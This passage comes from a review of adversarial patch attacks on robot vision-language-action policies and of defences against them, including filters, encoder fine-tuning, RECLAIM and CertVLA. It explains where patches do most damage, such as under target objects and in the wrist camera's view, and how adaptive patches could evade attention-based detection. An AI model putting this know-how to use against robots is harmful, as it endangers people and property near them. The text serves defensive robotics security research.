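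Although the attack had access to FastWAM's gradients, the cosine patch lowered success on FastWAM by only 30 points more than the random patch did, compared with 37.5 to 55.5 points more on policies not used to optimise it. This is probably because FastWAM copes badly with unfamiliar scenes in general, so the random patch already caused failures in many of the tasks that an optimised patch would disrupt.

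Other tests of FastWAM support this explanation. *iWAM* (2026) reports that, on familiar tasks, FastWAM performs as well as a variant that generates future images, but does much worse than that variant on unseen tasks and environments. In the LaWAM team's tests on a real robot, FastWAM folded a towel in 70 per cent of 30 trials under normal light and in 14 per cent of 50 trials with coloured light added. LaWAM's success rate fell less, from 90 to 68 per cent.

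### Moving the patch to a different object

The team tested whether the attacker can choose which object to target, using six Long tasks in which the robot has to move two objects. For example, if the robot had to put a can of soup and then a box of butter into a basket, and the optimisation had placed the patch under the soup, the team moved the same patch under the butter. They then ran each policy 60 times.

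Across the five policies, the robot completed the whole task in 10 of 300 rollouts with the RMS patch and in 7 of 300 with the cosine patch. It succeeded more often under the earlier attacks, from 33 rollouts with DRIFT to 142 with TAPDreamer.

Failures show that the patch disrupts a particular object only if the robot still handles the other one correctly. In the soup example, this means that the soup reaches the basket and the butter does not. The robot finished handling the unpatched object in 253 of the 290 failed rollouts with the RMS patch, and in 265 of 293 with the cosine patch. The pattern was weakest on π0, at 63 per cent of failures with the RMS patch and 69 per cent with the cosine patch. The team also watched the videos and found that most failures happened while the robot was handling the object above the patch.

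These results are good evidence that the patch's position influences when the robot fails. But the results table has no column for an unpatched scene or a random patch, so it doesn't show how much the optimised pattern affects which object the robot fails with. Some failures would probably happen with the butter anyway, because the robot has to finish with the soup first. The team also doesn't say how often the robot finished with the soup when the patch was under it. A large drop in that figure would have made the case that the patch affects which object the robot fails with much stronger.

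### Moving the patch away from the objects

In another test, the team put the finished patches at three fixed places on the tabletop, chosen without regard to the task objects. The table lists average success rates for the cosine patch and for a random patch under the object.

| Policy | Cosine, lower left | Cosine, centre | Cosine, lower right | Cosine, under the object | Random, under the object |
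|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 73.25% | 78.25% | 85.75% | 32.50% | 62.25% |
| LaWAM | 82.50% | 81.25% | 91.00% | 36.75% | 92.25% |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.25% | 74.75% | 90.75% | 38.75% | 86.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.00% | 78.00% | 85.50% | 50.00% | 87.50% |
| π0 | 77.00% | 50.50% | 82.50% | 26.00% | 76.25% |

Placing the patch under the object lowered success by at least 24.5 points more than the most damaging other position did. The RMS patch gave similar results. On FastWAM, a random patch under the object lowered success more than the optimised patch did anywhere else.

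The wrist camera probably explains part of this. As the gripper approaches an object, a patch beneath it fills more of the wrist image, just when the robot needs the most precision. A patch at the edge of the table may never come close to the wrist camera.

OAPA's test doesn't prove that other places on the table are safer, because the optimisation had always put the patch under an object. TAPDreamer found that a patch moved to a new corner lost nearly all its effect, but a patch optimised for that corner reduced success to zero. OAPA didn't optimise new patches for the other places. It also didn't test random patches there, so it is unknown how much of the remaining effect came from the pattern.

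Results on Cosmos Policy also suggest how much placement can matter. PASA-KV optimised a patch directly on that policy and pasted it near the edge of the main image, but the policy still succeeded in 89.2 per cent of Long rollouts. When OAPA placed a random patch under the object, the policy's success rate was 68 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different inference settings and only OAPA's patch appeared in the wrist image.

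### Tests on real robots

The team printed both OAPA patches and reported that each disrupted a real robot's tasks. The set-up and all the numbers are in a supplement, so the main paper doesn't show how large the effect was.

The attacker needs depth images, camera data and object positions to compute the patch, all of which a simulator provides. Once the patch is made, the attacker only has to lay it under an object. A real attack therefore depends on whether a patch computed in simulation still works with real cameras, lighting and printed colours. The optimisation varies rotation, brightness and contrast, but not the main camera's position or the printer's colour errors.

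TAPDreamer and PASA-KV, two of the comparison attacks, were also tested on real robots. On an SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, TAPDreamer reduced FastWAM's success from 92 per cent to zero over 50 trials per condition. The same patch reduced the success of DreamWAM, another world action model, from 80 to 20 per cent. PASA-KV used software to insert its patch into the head-camera image of a Piper arm, which then failed all ten trials on each of three tasks. This test did not cover the effects of printing, lighting and perspective on a physical patch lying on a table.

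## Defences tested against the patches

The simplest defence is to filter each camera image before the policy receives it. A filter needs no retraining and works with any policy, but the filters tested so far hardly weaken the patches.

### Image filters

Wang and colleagues tried four filters on OpenVLA, each at several strengths:

- JPEG compression, at quality settings from 50 down to 10, discards fine detail.
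- Bit-depth reduction leaves between 64 and 8 brightness levels per colour instead of 256.
- Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square, 3 to 9 pixels wide.
- Gaussian noise adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

One group plotted failure rates with and without a patch and concluded that its attack evaded most of the filters it tested. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested two filters against patches made from the first 30 frames of a task. The average failure rate was 81.0 per cent without a filter, 79.2 per cent with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2 per cent with a Gaussian blur of radius 2. They give no failure rates for filtered images without a patch, so it is unknown how much the filters alone raise the failure rate.

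Such filters are suited to attacks that change every pixel slightly. With 8 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.14 apart, so rounding cancels a change of 0.03 in roughly four pixels out of five. Rounding doesn't change a fully saturated patch pixel, because its value is already one of the 8 levels. Added noise averages out over the 14-by-14-pixel squares that OpenVLA's encoder works on. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts a square's average brightness by only 0.007.

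Blur removes fine patterns but not coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. With $\sigma=2$, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels lose more than 99 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 28 pixels keep 90 per cent. A patch 50 pixels wide can contain coarse patterns, and a blur strong enough to remove them would also remove the edges of the bowl and the gripper.

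### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Neither team describes optimising new patches with the filter in place, as an adaptive attacker who knows the defence would. Against JPEG compression, such an attacker could compress every training image and ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

Let $\pi_D$ be the defended policy, $\mathcal J$ the harm a patch does, and $\boldsymbol\delta_{\text{old}}$ a patch made on the undefended policy. Then

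$$\mathcal J(\boldsymbol\delta_{\text{old}};\pi_D)\ \le\ \max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \mathcal J(\boldsymbol\delta;\pi_D).$$

A test with old patches therefore gives only a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do, so it may overstate a defence's protection. This matters little for the filters, which failed even against patches made without regard to them, but much more for a defence that appears to work.

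Existing patches can also become less effective when a policy changes for reasons unrelated to defence. In the transfer tests by Lu and colleagues, UADA patches did much less harm to OpenVLA-OFT than to OpenVLA, although nobody had designed OpenVLA-OFT to resist patches. A defence that changes the policy may benefit from the same mismatch between patch and policy until someone optimises a patch on the changed policy.

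### Adversarial fine-tuning of the vision encoder

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right output despite an attack. Doing this for a complete VLA model is very expensive, so *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the study that introduced EDPA, retrains only OpenVLA's vision encoder. Let $\mathcal E_0$ be the original encoder, $\mathcal E$ the one in training, $v$ a clean image and $v\oplus\boldsymbol\delta$ the same image with a patch. The training minimises

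$$\tfrac12\,\|\mathcal E(v)-\mathcal E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|\mathcal E(v\oplus\boldsymbol\delta)-\mathcal E_0(v)\|^2 .$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged, so the language model can use the new encoder without retraining. The second pulls the features of a patched image towards those of the clean one, which is sometimes impossible to achieve. If the patch covers the bowl, the encoder has to produce the features of a bowl that isn't visible, and the team warns that such cases could make the encoder worse.

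The training patches come from EDPA. The encoder learns from every intermediate version of a patch, and the patch restarts from random colours every 1,000 rounds. At one update per round, a training patch gets at most about 1,000 updates, compared with 50,000 for a finished EDPA patch. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Patch | Before, average | After, Spatial | After, Object | After, Goal | After, Long | After, average |
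|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 49.0 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 50.2 | 27.2 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 61.4 |
| EDPA | 100 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 | 65.8 |

The fine-tuning removed nearly all the harm from random patches. Against optimised patches, it recovered about half of the lost performance for UPA, 46 per cent for EDPA and 26 per cent for UADA. On the Long suite, at least 86 per cent of rollouts still failed under each optimised patch.

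Without a patch, the defence increased failures by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points. Failures rose by 5.3 points on Object and 3.8 on Spatial, but fell by 4.1 on Goal.

It is unclear from the team's description whether they optimised new test patches on the retrained encoder. If they reused patches made on the original encoder, an attacker with the new weights could probably do more damage. Even if the EDPA patches were new, training and test used the same attack. UADA would be the more demanding test because its loss acts on the action, and the fine-tuning also helped least against it.

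### Finding and removing the patch

A defence can also try to find the patch and edit only that part of the image. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the policy or adding a second model. Its method looks for parts of the image that hold the encoder's attention over time. The gripper also holds attention, so the method calculates where the arm appears from the robot's joint positions and the camera's calibration, and gives less weight to attention there.

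This leaves up to five suspicious regions. RECLAIM tries nine edits on them, such as grey fill, blur and inpainting, which fills a region in from its surroundings. It scores each edit by

$$J=\frac{m_0-m}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|},$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the region's share of attention before and after the edit, $\Delta H$ is the fall in the uncertainty of the action probabilities, and $s$ is a scale set on normal images. If a region's share of attention drops from 20 to 4 per cent, the first term is 0.8. The second can never exceed 0.3, so attention dominates the choice. An edit also qualifies only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves the attention elsewhere looking similar. The search runs every 20 control steps, and the policy uses the chosen edit in between.

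Zhu and colleagues compared RECLAIM with PAD, a defence from computer vision. PAD uses image statistics to find patches, refines their outlines with a separate segmentation model and blacks them out. The table gives OpenVLA's percentage success rates over 80 rollouts without a patch and 240 with each kind of patch.

| Input | Defence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
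| No patch | None | 85.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| No patch | RECLAIM | 85.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Grey square | None | 80.0 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| Grey square | RECLAIM | 58.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 28.3 | 59.2 |
| UADA | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UADA | PAD | 26.7 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 40.8 |
| UADA | RECLAIM | 38.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

Success also rose sharply under other attacks, from 3.3 to 53.8 per cent under EDPA, from 0 to 54.6 under UPA-RFAS and from 8.8 to 38.3 under UPA. Zhu and colleagues ran a third defence, APEX, only on Object and Goal. It reached 47.5 per cent there under UADA, while RECLAIM averaged 67.5 per cent and PAD 59.2.

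Without a patch, RECLAIM appears to lower average success only slightly, because gains on Object and Goal offset a loss on Long. With 20 unpatched rollouts per suite, those gains amount to one and two extra successes respectively. The loss on Long is more credible, because the defence also lowered success there by 25 points with a grey square and with a scrambled UADA patch. Neither had done much harm without the defence, and RECLAIM's edits hardly overlapped them, so the damage came mainly from edits to other parts of the scene. On Long, the defended policy did no worse with a UADA patch than with no patch, so many of the remaining failures there may be due to the defence itself.

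RECLAIM raised the average time per control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds, compared with 2,420 for PAD. The delay is uneven, because RECLAIM pauses for almost 6 seconds at every search. A simulator waits during the pause, but a real robot would have to stop or act on an unchecked image.

When RECLAIM finds that an edit no longer passes its checks, it leaves the image as it is until the next search, up to 19 steps later. This delay matters because removing a patch doesn't undo its effects. In removal tests by Wu and colleagues, two seconds with a patch did more lasting damage than equally large errors in a constant direction on all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks.

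When Zhu and colleagues ran the search more often, at every step, and didn't keep earlier choices, success under UADA fell to 4.2 per cent. A single search therefore seems unreliable, and much of the protection comes from keeping a good edit once it is found. The patches in these tests stayed at fixed pixels in one camera's image, which favours that strategy, so a wrist camera would be a harder test.

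RECLAIM helped a second policy, NORA, much less. Under the UADA attack, NORA succeeded in 37.1 per cent of rollouts without the defence and 40.1 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. No whole number of successes in 240 rollouts gives 40.1 per cent, so some runs seem to be missing.

All the patches were made before the defence was applied, and Zhu and colleagues report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method could optimise a patch with a penalty for holding attention, or place it close to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention. Such a patch might be weaker than UADA, but a test would be needed to measure the difference.

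Horiba and colleagues intervene in the policy's internal activity when a detector identifies a patch, leaving the image and the weights unchanged. Their UADA detector responds to noise patches but rarely to plain ones, so it detects a certain kind of disturbance rather than any foreign object. An adaptive attacker could look for a harmful patch that the detector misses.

### Masks with a guarantee

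*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers the image with overlapping masks, one at a time, so that at least one hides any patch up to a certain size without the defence having to find it. Square masks $M$ pixels wide, placed at intervals of $s$ pixels, can hide any patch up to $P=M-s+1$ pixels wide. For example, masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 pixels can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

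For each mask $i$, the method computes the policy's action $A_i$ with that mask alone. It then adds every second mask $j$ in turn and compares the result $A_{i,j}$ with $A_i$:

$$\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}}\le\tau\quad\text{for every } j.$$

The distance $d$ has the same form as NAD, and $Q_{i,j}$ is the 95th percentile of the disagreement that this pair of masks causes on clean images. If $A_i$ passes for every $j$, the robot carries it out and the method certifies the step.

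The guarantee holds because one of the second masks, $j^\star$, hides the whole patch, so $A_{i,j^\star}$ is the same as it would have been without the patch. The method has checked that $A_i$ is close to $A_{i,j^\star}$. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the attacker made the patch, so the certificate also holds against adaptive attackers, provided the patch fits within the size limit in every defended camera view. The 38-pixel limit the team used in some tests would exclude the 50-pixel patches of most earlier attacks on OpenVLA.

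A certified action is close to what the policy would do with part of the image hidden. It leads to success only if the policy can still do the task with that part hidden, which the team states as a separate assumption. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO under attack. "Certified" counts only successful rollouts in which every step passed certification.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
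|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The team measured these rates under particular attacks, so they are not guaranteed minimums. A different patch could make more steps fail the check without contradicting the certificate. When a step fails, the method falls back on an uncertified action.

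The table also lacks success rates for the undefended policies, so it doesn't show how much the masks helped. OpenVLA's 94.0 per cent is well above the roughly 75 per cent it usually achieves without a patch, so the extra fine-tuning must explain part of it. π0 had success rates of 83.5 to 86.0 per cent against earlier transferred patches with no defence.

The team set $\tau$ so that up to half of clean episodes may contain a step that fails the check. A looser threshold would certify more episodes but allow larger differences between actions. The method is also slow. With 64 masks, one of the tested settings, a certified action takes at least 66 passes through the policy, and a query on which every mask fails can take up to 4,161.

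Using one arm of a real two-armed Piper robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch and 6 with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. A difference of two trials is too small to show that the defence helped.

### Extra cameras and checks on the action

The EDPA study suggests that using several camera views may make a policy more robust, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which use several views, failed less often than OpenVLA. But these policies also differ in many other ways, and the study doesn't test the effect of adding a camera alone. A second view can help only if it gives the policy information that the patch doesn't distort. Yang and colleagues' ball did the most harm when all the cameras could see it.

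Evidence for checks on the output is equally weak. Jiang's method, which takes the median of overlapping action predictions, helps only if the patch is visible briefly. Because some patches resemble joints, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether the joints a policy appears to see are physically possible for the robot, but they didn't test this. RECLAIM uses the arm's geometry for a related purpose, and removing that component lowered its average success by only 2.5 points.

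### Limits on speed, force and workspace

All these defences try to restore the robot's performance on its task. Ordinary robot safety measures instead limit the harm a wrong movement can do. Wang and colleagues list several, including limits on force and speed, safety zones, and systems that detect and respond to collisions.

A controller can enforce a speed or workspace limit using the joint sensors, which a patch doesn't affect. With a limit of 250 mm per second and six control steps a second, the gripper moves at most 42 mm between steps, whatever the policy outputs. Halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. These limits also hold against adaptive attackers, as long as they don't rely on the attacked camera, for example to detect a person.

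A robot can stay within limits on speed, force and working area and still fail its task. Tae and Lee's DRIFT patches made π0 close its gripper before reaching the object, which breaks no speed or force limit. A slow arm inside its permitted area can also do harm, such as by knocking over a glass or picking up the wrong object.

A defence could also stop the robot when it suspects a patch. CertVLA's check could trigger the stop, but at the published setting it might stop up to half of normal episodes. Stopping the robot also lets an attacker succeed if they only want the task to fail. A test would therefore have to count completed tasks, safe stops and harmful movements separately. The defence studies report task success but not forces, speeds or collisions, so they don't show whether a defended robot is safer when it fails.
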